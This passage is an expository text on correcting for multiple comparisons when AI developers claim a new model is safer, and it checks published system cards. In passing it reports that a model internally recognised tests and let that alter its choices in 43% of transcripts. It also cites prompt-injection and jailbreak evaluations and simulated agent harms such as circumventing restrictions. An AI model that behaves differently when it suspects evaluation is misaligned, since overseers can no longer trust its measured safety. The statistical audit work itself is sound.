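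Ordinary BH estimates the share of false findings by dividing the expected number of false findings by the number of findings before filtering. Suppose 30 of 100 comparisons, spread over ten categories, have p-values at or below 0.015. BH estimates that 5% of the 30 are false (100 × 0.015/30) and accepts them all. If the developer then names only the strongest benchmark in each category, ten remain, and the estimate for those rises to 15% (100 × 0.015/10). Focused BH would lower the cut-off to about 0.005.

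A filter can also select findings by direction. With two-sided p-values and the rule "keep only the findings that favour the new model", Focused BH has the same thresholds as separate one-sided BH at q/2. For the padded suite, the rule "report only the ten doubtful categories" reduces the chance of a false finding to 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary because the procedure still corrects for 100 tests. A developer who knows beforehand that it will report only those ten categories should define the family as those ten.

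Katsevich and colleagues prove that the FDR stays within q under either of two main sets of conditions. The first is that the p-values are positively dependent in the sense BH requires and the filter is *monotonic*, meaning that smaller p-values or more findings never shorten the filtered list. Naming one benchmark per category is a monotonic filter. The second is that the comparisons are independent, in which case almost any fixed rule works, even after a preliminary screen that judges each comparison by its own p-value. With a monotonic filter, the unfiltered list at the same cut-off also has an FDR within q, so the developer can publish the short list in the summary and the long one in the appendix.

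The method requires the developer to write down the reporting rule before seeing the results, in a form that software can apply to every candidate list, and then to report whatever the rule selects. "The results that our customers will find most interesting" isn't precise enough for software to apply.

### Choosing a list after seeing everything

Until recently, no FDR method let researchers shorten or change their list of findings after looking at all the data. BH's guarantee fails even when researchers keep only the strongest few findings, if they decide how many to keep after looking. Xu and colleagues have worked out exactly when researchers can choose freely after seeing the data.

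Their theory uses *e-values*. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Rejecting the hypothesis in a single test at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least 20. In the 600-prompt example, 21 discordant prompts favoured the new model and 9 the old. If the developer had decided beforehand to look for a 70–30 split, its e-value could be the probability of this result under that split divided by the probability under an even split. That ratio is about 12, which is too low to reject the hypothesis, although the one-sided p-value was 0.021. Tests based on e-values are often stricter than tests based on p-values in this way.

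The theory requires an e-value for every possible group of comparisons, measuring the evidence against the hypothesis that the new model is safer on none of the comparisons in that group. A list is permissible if every group's share of the list is at most 0.05 times that group's e-value. One group consists of exactly the comparisons on which the new model is not safer. Nobody knows which group that is, but its share of the list is the false discovery proportion. For every permissible list, that proportion is therefore at most 0.05 times that group's e-value, which averages at most 1. The bound covers all permissible lists at once, so the developer may look at everything before picking one. Xu and colleagues also prove that every method controlling the FDR has this form.

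In an example adapted from theirs, three benchmarks have e-values of 40, 10 and 10, and the e-value of a group is the average of its members' values. The developer may report the first benchmark alone or with one of the others. It may not report all three, because the second and third together have an e-value of 10, which allows them to make up at most half of the list, and they would make up two-thirds. The same limit rules out reporting the second or third without the first.

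The developer may also change which error rate to control after seeing the results. All the findings that could each be reported alone together satisfy the familywise standard, so a report can include a short list that anyone may quote from and a longer one that only the FDR guarantee covers. If the e-values don't depend on the 5% level, the developer can also choose the level after seeing the results. The guarantee is then that the share of false findings divided by the chosen level is at most 1 on average.

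How much choice this gives a developer in practice depends on the method. Plain BH gives almost none. With the e-values that Xu and colleagues construct for it, the developer can report only the full BH list or an empty one, unless BH finds a difference on every comparison, in which case the developer can report any part of the list. Goeman's improved version, closed BH, never finds fewer differences than BH and often finds more, but the developer can replace its list only with one of the same length that swaps in comparisons with similar p-values. Goeman calls this freedom "essentially negligible". A developer who uses closed BH can't go back to the shorter BH list afterwards.

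Stricter methods give a developer real choice over which findings to report. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, for example, is valid under any dependence between comparisons, but it divides each BH threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 5.2 for a hundred comparisons. Xu and colleagues' closed version finds more than the original and produces several lists of findings to choose from. On two standard data sets with 34 and 50 comparisons, it made 8 and 15 discoveries at the 5% level, while BH made 11 and 20. On these data sets, a developer using the closed version instead of BH would lose about a quarter of its findings, but would have some freedom to choose among the rest and would not have to assume anything about dependence.

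The theory also suits comparisons among several rival models, because these constrain one another. If model A is exactly as safe as B, and B exactly as safe as C, then A is exactly as safe as C. Four models have six pairwise comparisons and 63 possible combinations with at least one tie, but Xu and colleagues point out that only 14 of these are logically possible. In their example, ignoring the other 49 raises the number of differences the analyst may report from one to three. This gain depends on exact ties, however, and probably disappears for anyone who agrees with Tukey that two models are never exactly equal.

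### Comparisons that the developer ran and left out

All these methods assume that the family is complete, and none can correct for a missing comparison. Suppose a developer runs 100 comparisons between two equally safe models, keeps the 10 with the smallest p-values for "safer", and applies one-sided BH to those 10 as if they were the whole family. The developer will report at least one improvement about half the time, instead of 5% of the time. Holm's method would do little better, at about 40%, because it would also divide the significance level by 10 instead of 100.

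Choosing which rival models to report can also produce a false claim of greater safety. A developer might test its model against five equally safe competitors on one benchmark and publish only the comparison that came out best. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant "win" at the 5% level would be 23%. The published comparison would look like a single planned test that needed no correction.

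Leaving out a comparison is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results, for example if the licence for a benchmark expired before testing began. An omission is harder to judge when the developer discards a benchmark as faulty. The fault may be real, but if the developer looks for faults only in benchmarks where the new model did badly, the remaining comparisons will favour it. The developer can avoid this by registering the full list of comparisons before running them and accounting for each one afterwards. Without such a list, an outsider can only estimate how many unpublished comparisons it would take to undo the claim.

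## Comparisons that share models, prompts or graders

Even when the family is complete, the correction can fail if the comparisons depend on one another. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the comparisons are independent, or that they are dependent only in ways that leave the guarantee valid. Safety comparisons often share prompts, a grader or a model, so an analyst needs to know which kinds of dependence those are.

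### When dependence is harmless

In the proof for BH, a tie wrongly reported as a difference makes up 1/R of the R findings. If the luck that causes this error also tends to produce other findings, R is larger when the error happens, so the error is a smaller share of the findings. If the same luck removes other findings, the error is a larger share, and the false discovery rate can exceed q.

The harmless case is *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, it requires that when a tie's p-value is smaller, the other p-values tend to be smaller too, or at least no larger. Fithian and Lei explain that for normally distributed statistics, one-sided tests meet this condition if no two statistics are negatively correlated. Two-sided tests fail it if any two are correlated, even positively.

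Suppose a new model is truly as safe as the old one on hate speech and safer on harassment, and the two categories share prompts. If those prompts happen to favor the new model, the one-sided p-values for "safer" fall in both categories. If they favor the old model, the two-sided p-value for hate speech can be just as small, but the one for harassment rises. A small two-sided p-value in one category can therefore accompany either a smaller or a larger one in the other. Separate one-sided BH avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it to pooled two-sided BH.

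Whether a suite meets the one-sided condition depends on what its comparisons share. Overlapping prompts usually help or hurt the new model in several categories at once, which doesn't violate the condition. The exception is when the same response improves one score and worsens another, which can make the two comparisons negatively correlated. For example, if a suite scores the same borderline prompts for both harmful help and needless refusal, a refusal improves the harmful-help score and worsens the needless-refusal score.

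Using a single grader for all categories also tends to correlate the results. If the grader is lenient towards the new model's phrasing in one run, the new model scores higher in every category. A lasting preference for one model is a different problem, because it makes the p-values themselves invalid.

Comparing several models with one another produces negative correlations. If model B scores too well by chance, A looks worse against B, while B looks better against C. When the three scores are equally noisy, the differences A − B and B − C have a correlation of −0.5. But A − B and A − C have a correlation of +0.5, because chance error in A's score shifts both differences in the same direction. A developer who tests only whether its own model is safer than each rival therefore normally stays within the harmless case, while one who tests every pair doesn't.

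### How far the error rate can rise

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that BH controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided tests of normally distributed statistics, whatever their correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* disproved this in July 2026, with a proof that GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. The counterexample has a false discovery rate above 1.04% at a level of 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then constructed worse cases:

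| Level q | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

These cases need very many comparisons and an unfavorable pattern of correlations. In the one-sided case, the ties are positively correlated with one another but negatively correlated with the real differences. The worst-case false discovery rate may be higher than in these cases, but *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that it is at most of the order of q × log(1/q), however many comparisons there are. An analyst could therefore keep the rate below the intended level by choosing a small enough q.

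An excess of one to three percentage points is small compared with the error from reading one direction of a pooled analysis. Winkler and colleagues repeated their simulations with a correlation of 0.25 between all 2,000 tests. These are the average false discovery proportions on the side with fewer or no real effects, using BH at 5%:

| Real effects and method | Independent tests | Correlation 0.25 |
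|---|---|---|
| 25% one way, none the other: pooled two-sided | 99.6–99.9% | 68.6–69.7% |
| 25% one way, none the other: separate one-sided, screened | 4.2–4.7% | 2.6–2.7% |
| 10% and 40%: pooled two-sided | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% and 40%: separate one-sided | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 10% and 40%: split-by-sign | 3.6% | 2.6% |

The drop from nearly 100% to about 70% means only that about 30% of the repetitions had no findings on the empty side. Any finding there is still false. When tests are correlated, shared luck moves all the ties in the same direction. A direct calculation from the simulation's set-up gives about two false findings on the empty side when the shared luck is average, about five when it is one standard deviation towards that side, and usually none when it is one standard deviation the other way.

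The simulation covers only positive correlations of equal size, so it provides little evidence about suites that compare every pair of models. It does suggest that separating the directions still works when categories share prompts or a grader. Theory also supports this for one-sided tests, but for split-by-sign BH, which uses two-sided p-values, the only evidence is the simulation.

### Why one report can be much worse than the average

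Correlation between tests can make the share of false findings in any one report less predictable, even when it barely changes the false discovery rate. When 25% of the tests had real effects, all in one direction, the rate over both directions under pooled two-sided BH was 3.8% for independent tests and 3.9% for correlated ones. Judging from the confidence intervals that Winkler and colleagues report, however, the false share varied between repetitions by about 7 percentage points for correlated tests and about 1 point for independent ones.

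When there are many independent ties, good and bad luck roughly balance out, so the number of false findings is fairly stable. It varies more when the ties share their luck. In the same calculation, about 1% of the findings are false when the shared luck is average. When it is two standard deviations from average, about 12% are false in one direction and 16% in the other.

Lei's two-sided example is more extreme. At q = 0.05, its formula implies that in 84% of analyses, about 5% of the findings are false. In the other 16%, the false share rises with the size of the chance error that the tests have in common, and in about 0.3% of analyses every finding is false. A developer runs the analysis once, so "FDR controlled at 5%" is a weaker assurance about its report when all the categories share one set of prompts. Repeating the tests on new prompts would show whether the findings depended on chance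 in the first set.

### Corrections that allow for dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence among the p-values. It amounts to running BH at 0.0096 instead of 0.05 for a hundred comparisons, and at 0.017 in the ten-category example. Applied to the example's one-sided p-values for "safer", it keeps two of the four findings, the same two that pass Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.005.

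With a hundred comparisons, the Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off is stricter than Bonferroni's unless there are at least six findings, so Holm's method is better when the analyst expects only a few. For longer lists of findings, *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) and *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offer improved versions of Benjamini-Yekutieli.

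Improvements and regressions still need to be analyzed separately. In the example with 60 regressions and 40 ties, applying the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to the pooled two-sided p-values would produce a false "safer" finding in about 11% of analyses if the comparisons were independent.

Fithian and Lei's method, *conditional calibration*, uses the actual correlations instead of guarding against the worst ones. It gives each comparison its own cut-off:

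1. Take one comparison and hold fixed the part of the other results that is independent of it.
2. Suppose that this comparison is a tie, and work through every value that luck could give its test statistic. The correlations determine how the other results would change with it.
3. For each value, check whether the comparison would be a finding and estimate how many findings there would be. Average its share of the list over all the values.
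4. Adjust the comparison's cut-off so that this average is at most q/m.

The false discovery rate is the sum of these averages over the ties, so it is at most q. To keep this guarantee, the method sometimes has to drop findings at random. Fithian and Lei consider this undesirable, and they also give versions that never need to do it. In their simulations with 1,000 tests and ten real effects, the method found slightly more than ordinary BH. A version based on Benjamini-Yekutieli found about as much as BH and far more than the original Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure.

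Fithian and Lei also prove that their method keeps the directional FDR within q when an analyst runs two-sided tests and reads off the directions. That rate covers both directions together, so a developer who reports only improvements should run the one-sided version separately for each direction. Goeman notes that the method needs the exact form of the dependence, which is the main obstacle to using it. A safety analyst would have to estimate the correlations from prompt-by-prompt scores, which makes the guarantee approximate.

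A third option is to resample whole prompts, which preserves the dependence between scores without the analyst having to describe it. To compare two models on several categories, the analyst tosses a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swaps the models' labels on every score for that prompt, in all categories. Variants of one request share a single coin toss. The analyst then records the largest standardized difference in favour of the new model across the categories. After repeating the swapping and recording several thousand times, the analyst takes the value that only 5% of the repetitions exceed as the cut-off for every category. This limits the familywise error rate for "safer" findings, provided that tied models would have responded interchangeably to each prompt.

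The gain from resampling over Bonferroni's method can be small. With nine categories and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the cut-off falls from 2.54 to about 2.42 standard errors. Resampling is also harder to justify for controlling the false discovery rate. Fithian and Lei point out that some earlier resampling methods for this rely on real differences having p-values near zero, which they think is probably optimistic for data sets of ordinary size.

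### Comparing every pair of models

A leaderboard with K models has K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 45 for ten models. In 1999, Williams, Jones and Tukey conjectured that BH works for all pairs despite the negative correlations between some of them, and supported this with extensive simulations. They assumed that no two groups (here, models) are exactly equal, and found that BH at level q kept the share of findings with the wrong direction within q/2.

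Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a version of the conjecture for large samples. In the limit, the directional FDR is at most q/2 × (1 + the share of pairs that are ties). At q = 0.05, this bound is 5% if all the models tie and 2.5% if none do. They also proved that the share of false discoveries in a single analysis is very unlikely to exceed the bound by much, a stronger result than control of the average.

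The proof has several conditions:

- The number of models and the number of observations per model both grow without limit, and the number of models doesn't grow too fast relative to the observations.
- Sample sizes and variances are roughly similar across models, and extreme scores are not too common.
- At least one pair of models differs by a very large amount. With ten models and equal variances and sample sizes, the requirement is about 12 standard errors.
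- The observations for different models are independent.

Most safety leaderboards fail the last condition because all the models answer the same prompts. The result is encouraging for a large leaderboard, but it guarantees nothing for four models on one shared test set. It also covers only the full list of pairs, so it doesn't apply when a developer reports only the pairs that its own model won.

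Familywise methods are more practical when only a few models are compared. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Without correction, at least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations. The rate would be 26% for six independent tests, but these tests overlap because each model appears in three pairs. With Bonferroni's correction, the rate fell to 4.2%.

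Mandujano Reyes also compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The test doesn't measure safety, but comparing many pairs of models raises the same problem. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. One of those three narrowly missed significance under another reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033.

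The correction should cover every pair of models on a leaderboard, even though readers often compare only neighbouring ranks, because the results determined which models became neighbours. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU, an older knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. The analysis used published averages, so it couldn't pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

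### Claiming that one model is the safest

"Our model is the safest of the ten" is a single claim, but it is false if any rival is at least as safe. The right test depends on whether the developer chose which model to make the claim about before seeing the results.

If it did, it can test its model against each of the nine rivals with a one-sided test and use the largest of the nine p-values. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) gives the short proof and credits it to Berger. If the claim is false, at least one rival is equally safe or safer. The p-value against that rival is at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and the largest p-value can't be smaller than that one. The developer therefore needs no correction for running nine tests, however the tests depend on one another.

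Requiring the model to beat every rival reduces statistical power. Suppose it has an 80% chance of passing the test against any one of nine rivals that are as safe as one another. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, its chance of passing all nine is only about 40%.

The same rule prevents a developer from padding its results with weak rivals, because adding another one can't reduce the largest p-value in a category. In the earlier example with nine weak rivals and one equally safe one, the chance of a false win over the equally safe rival was about 37%. Applying BH to the largest p-value from each of the ten categories reduces that chance to 5%.

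If the developer picks the model after seeing the scores, for example by announcing whichever of ten models did best, the one-sided test is too lenient. Hung and Fithian show that a two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is then enough to confirm the winner's lead over all the others, however many models there are. In their example, a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, the leading candidate had 276 votes and the runner-up 214. The two-sided test gave a p-value of 0.006, which confirmed that the leader was ahead of every other candidate.

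This shortcut requires a certain symmetry in the models' results, which independent samples of the same number of prompts for each model would provide. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, show what can go wrong when some scores are noisier than others. In an example with five groups, four have precise scores and the fifth, which is truly the best, has a very noisy score. When the best group scores low, one of the others wins, and the test against the runner-up can give a p-value of 0.000000002 even though the winner isn't the best. The test's error rate is at least 34.4% instead of 5%. A safety leaderboard could have the same problem if one rival answered far fewer prompts than the rest.

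*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) provides a test that allows for both unequal noise and shared prompts. The analyst divides the winner's lead over each rival by the standard error of that lead, then runs a two-sided test against the rival with the smallest result, which may not be the runner-up. At the 5% level, the winner has to lead every rival by at least 1.96 standard errors. With ten models, Tukey's test for all pairs requires about 3.2, because it also covers claims about the other pairs. If the analyst names the model in advance, it has to lead every rival by only 1.64.

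Sood's test assumes normally distributed scores with known correlations, so it needs enough prompts to estimate the correlations and enough failures for the normal approximation to work. An evaluation with near-perfect safety scores may have too few of both. In the earlier test on plain risky queries in Chinese, for example, Qwen3.5 gave only one fewer unsafe response than MiniMax-M2.5, which is far too small a difference to show that Qwen3.5 is the safest of the four models.

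## Checking a published claim that one model is safer

Most people who rely on a safety claim have only a table of averages and a few sentences of summary. How much they can check depends on what else the developer discloses: the number of comparisons, the sample sizes, the uncertainty in each score, the test used to call a difference "significant", any correction for multiple comparisons, and the results that favor each model.

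### What developers disclose

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" in its safety overview for the model. The overview uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times, including in "significant compute cost" and "significant investigations", where the word can only mean large. The full system card describes evaluations of these scenarios, in which a user's intention to harm themselves or others emerges gradually over a conversation. OpenAI reports "significant gains on all evaluation sets" there but names no statistical test, so the claim may mean only that the gains were large. For the one regression on image inputs, however, OpenAI writes "not statistically significant", which implies a test.

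Other parts of the card are more precise. One table of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) includes 95% confidence intervals. The security company Gray Swan tested 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

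One table compares Astra with Sol on seven kinds of harmful action in simulated workplaces, each with and without an instruction to ask the user for confirmation. Astra did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other. The table gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, but some differences are so large that this hardly matters, such as the fall in unauthorized transactions from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra. Others are tiny, such as the fall in circumventing restrictions from 0.2% to 0.0%, which could be a single failure in about 500 runs.

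Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the harmlessness results as "mixed". Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and combined the results into one rate of harmless responses. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the rate was 94.67% ± 0.73 for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% ± 0.16 for Opus 5, the previous release. With the Claude.ai app's system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the higher rate, at 99.53% against 98.54% for Opus 5.

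Anthropic doesn't state beside these tables what the ± ranges represent, and the p-value for the 1.67-point gap depends heavily on this. Assuming the two results come from separate samples, the p-value is about 0.00001 if the ranges are 95% intervals and about 0.025 if they are single standard errors. The larger value would fail a Bonferroni correction for just three comparisons. Fable 5.1's range is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's. If both are simple 95% intervals, the widths would correspond to about 3,600 independent responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5.

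In longer conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% (± 6 points) of the time without a system prompt, compared with 89% (± 5 points) for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls such differences "within the margin of error". If the ranges are 95% intervals, Fable 5.1 could be from 13 points worse to 3 points better, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

Anthropic does give a sample size for its new tests on influence operations, which used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation between results within a scenario were 0.3, these 160 conversations would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

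Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that the model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. On prompt injection, Anthropic claims similar or better performance on every evaluation "we report". That wording limits the claim to the published evaluations, and readers can't tell from it whether there were others.

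OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, is a better case for recounting because its category tables are complete. The card compares a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The next table compares this card with the Astra and Fable 5.1 cards.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
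| Comparisons with an earlier model | 14 on workplace harms, 6 on teen safety, 3 on long mental-health conversations, and others | 21 in the four main sets of safety scores | 16 policy areas in 7 languages, combined into one rate, plus longer conversations |
| Sample sizes | 1,810 injection attacks and over 54,000 simulated coding tasks; none beside the workplace harms | None beside the 21 comparisons | 160 conversations on influence operations |
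| Intervals | 95% for one set of jailbreaks | None beside the 21 comparisons | ± ranges with no stated level |
| Test behind "significant" | None named with the claims above | None named with the safety scores | Margin of error instead of a named test |
| Correction for multiple tests | None named with these results | None named with these results | None named with these results |
| Results in both directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

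A different problem affects the alignment tests in Anthropic's newest card, which covers the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43% of test transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), highlights the 43% figure and says Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If a new model behaves better only because it recognises more tests, many comparisons will favour it at once, and no correction for multiple testing can remove that advantage.

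### Correcting over every comparison, reported or not

Research software such as *evalci* can handle part of this bookkeeping. Given a table of results, it compares every pair of models and corrects across all the pairs, including those the analyst doesn't plan to report. It can also split the results by benchmark or category, so nine models and ten categories would form one family of 360 comparisons.

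The library offers both Holm's method and BH. Its p-values appear to be two-sided, so choosing BH amounts to pooled two-sided BH. A developer that ran BH on all pairs but published only its own model's wins would have the problem described earlier, which Holm's method would avoid.

The choice of correction method can change the result, as the paper's case study shows. With Holm's method, the differences for three of the 36 pairs on MMLU were not significant. Recalculating from the published accuracies gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for those three. BH's threshold for the largest of 36 p-values is 0.05, so BH would find significant differences for all 36 pairs.

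Resampling also puts a lower limit on the p-values. With 10,000 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001 (about 0.0001). In a family of more than about 500 comparisons, Holm's first threshold is below that limit, so no difference could be significant, however large. The paper advises using more reshuffles when very small p-values matter.

Three correlations in *ProactBench* remained significant under BH but not under Holm's method. BH's guarantee applies to the whole list of findings, so it doesn't cover any one of these three quoted alone.

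### Checking a report step by step

A reader can check a safety claim in this order:

1. Find the family. Count every comparison in the report, including those that the summary omits, and note which older model is the baseline. Look for later corrections too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because of a faulty configuration.
2. Count the results in each direction, whether or not they are significant.
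3. Identify the procedure: the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, the correction, and the set of comparisons that the correction covers.
4. Compare the guarantee with the sentence in the summary. A limit on errors in both directions together doesn't support a list of improvements.
5. Recompute whatever the published numbers allow.

In OpenAI's August card, the family has at least 21 comparisons between Sol and the June version: eight on harmful requests, six on teen safety, four on images and three on long conversations. The card also reports the same tests for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which brings the total to at least 42.

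The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Across the eight kinds of harmful request, Sol scored higher than the June version in two and lower in six, but higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant in six and lower in two. OpenAI based its claims on the June version, which was then running in ChatGPT. Of the four older versions in the table, Sol compared least favorably with that one.

Sol scored higher in 7 of the 21 comparisons and lower in 14. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time, so the count by itself is weak evidence that Sol is less safe. Without the teen categories, Sol scored lower in 13 of 15, and the same calculation gives 0.7%. But the only reason to leave those categories out is that Sol mostly scored higher in them, so the 0.7% figure exaggerates the evidence.

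OpenAI found Sol comparable to the June version except on gore, sexual content, and self-harm in long conversations. Sol scored lower on all three. OpenAI also lists gore as an exception for Luna, but Luna's score rose from 0.827 to 0.865. The summary doesn't give the direction of the difference, so readers need the table to see that the two models' gore scores moved in opposite directions.

OpenAI names no test or correction with these results, so the procedure is harder to identify. If it used an uncorrected two-sided test at 0.05, each tie had a 2.5% chance of appearing as a regression. With 21 ties, we would expect about 0.5 false regressions by chance, or about a sixth of the three OpenAI found. For all three to remain significant under separate one-sided BH in a family of 21, the largest of their one-sided p-values would have to be at most 0.0071.

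For one of the regressions, self-harm, OpenAI also ran online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses. It plans to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The summary reports the regressions openly, but readers still can't tell how likely each one is to be real.

The word "comparably" has less support, because OpenAI defines it only as "no statistically significant difference". The scores suggest that some categories may have few prompts. The hate scores of the six models in the table take only three values, 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965, which match zero, one and two failures on 57 prompts. The extremism scores match three, four and five failures on 53 prompts. These are the smallest test sets that fit the scores, but larger ones could also fit.

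If the extremism test did have 53 prompts, Sol's drop from 0.943 to 0.906 means it failed on two more prompts than the June version. No paired test could have found that difference significant, because even if Sol failed on the same three prompts plus two others, the two-sided p-value would be 0.5. Sol could therefore be substantially worse in this category and still be reported as comparable.

The teen scores are more puzzling. On eating disorders, Sol scored 0.808 and the June version 0.635, a gain of 17 points, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in the teen categories. Two older versions scored 0.637 and 0.635. If every response simply passed or failed and each model gave the same number of responses, scores that close but not equal require more than 330 responses per model. With that many independent responses, a 17-point gain would have a p-value below one in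 a million.

This could have several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have sampled many responses to a small number of prompts and accounted for that in the statistical test, or the grader may have awarded partial credit. The sentence may refer only to the categories that OpenAI hadn't already described as gains. Knowing the number of prompts and which test OpenAI used would show whether any of these explanations is right.

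### When the number of tests is unknown

The first step fails if a developer publishes its successes without the total number of comparisons. Suppose it makes eight "safer" claims, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.01 or less. When two models are equally safe, a comparison has at most a 1% chance of producing such a p-value. Chance would therefore produce about 0.5 false claims on average if the developer ran 50 comparisons of equally safe models, and about 4 if it ran 400.

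| Ties tested | Expected false claims | Estimated false share of the eight | Chance of eight or more from ties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 5% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 50 | 0.5 | 6% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 | 12.5% | About 1 in 120,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 4 | 50% | 5% |

The last two columns measure different things. Even with 400 ties, luck alone would rarely produce eight claims, so the developer has probably found at least some real improvements. But about half of the eight claims may still be false, and nobody can tell which ones. The last column assumes that the comparisons are independent. If they share prompts or a grader, many false claims would be more likely to occur together.

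The reader can also calculate how many comparisons the family can contain before the claim fails. One-sided BH keeps all the findings if the size of the family is at most the number of findings times q, divided by the largest p-value. For the eight findings here, with q = 0.05 and a largest p-value of 0.01, that limit is 40 comparisons. If the largest p-value were 0.0001, the limit would be 4,000. A developer that publishes exact p-values instead of "p < 0.01" therefore makes its claims much easier to defend.

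The next step is to compare that limit with a plausible total. A suite with 16 policy areas and seven languages, like Anthropic's, produces 112 tests if the analyst tests each combination separately. If all 112 were ties, luck would produce 1.1 claims on average at the 0.01 level, or 14% of a list of eight. The total should also include tests that the developer repeated with another grader or another version of the new model, if it would have published those results had they looked better.

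This shows how much the claim depends on a number that the developer knows and the reader doesn't, but it doesn't show that the developer left anything out.

### What to publish with each claim

Some common claims are true only if the model does better in every comparison. OpenAI's statement that Astra did better in all six teen categories is false if even one category failed to improve, and a claim to be the safest of ten models is similar. Such claims are hard to establish because every individual test has to succeed, but for the same reason they need no correction for multiple tests, and each test can use the full 5% level.

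To support a claim that it is no worse in any category, a model must pass the test for every category. With 20 independent categories and 80% power per test, a model that is exactly as safe as its predecessor has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 99% power per test, which takes roughly two and a half times as many prompts.

Repeated claims that each new model is comparable to the last can also hide a gradual decline. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, and later called Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5, with a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests. Two drops that each fit within a 2-point margin can add up to nearly 4 points. A developer can catch this by comparing every new model with the same older one.

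The table below lists a sufficient procedure for each kind of claim. Every row assumes valid p-values and a fair grader, so the developer should also publish the number of prompts and the grader's error rates for each model. The rows that use BH also assume that any dependence between comparisons is of a kind that still lets BH control the false discovery rate.

| Sentence to publish | Sufficient procedure | Minimum to disclose |
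|---|---|---|
| "The new model is safer on self-harm", as the only planned claim | One one-sided test at 5% | The dated plan, and how many prompts favoured each model |
| "The models differ on these comparisons" | Pooled two-sided BH | The size of the family and all findings in both directions |
| "The new model is safer on these comparisons", with the direction fixed in advance | Separate one-sided BH at 5% | The dated plan, the size of the family, every "safer" finding and its p-value |
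| The same sentence, with the direction chosen after the results | Separate one-sided BH at 2.5% in each direction | The size of the family, the findings in both directions and their p-values |
| "The new model is safer on self-harm", picked from a longer list | Holm's method on both one-sided p-values from every comparison | The number of comparisons and the adjusted p-value |
| "These are the strongest improvements in each category" | Focused BH on the one-sided p-values | The selection rule, its date, and the results before and after selection |
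| "The new model is safer on at least 10 of these 56 benchmarks" | Heller and Solari's lower limits, with Fisher's or Simes's method chosen in advance | The chosen method, all 56 p-values, and how the benchmarks overlap |
| "The new model is safer in all six categories" | A one-sided test at 5% in each category, all of which must succeed | All six p-values and differences |
| "The new model is no worse in any category" | A non-inferiority test at 5% in each category, all of which must succeed | The margins, set in advance, and every confidence interval |
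| "Our model is the safest of these ten", with the model named in advance | A one-sided test at 5% against each rival, all of which must succeed | The rivals, how each was tested, and the largest p-value |
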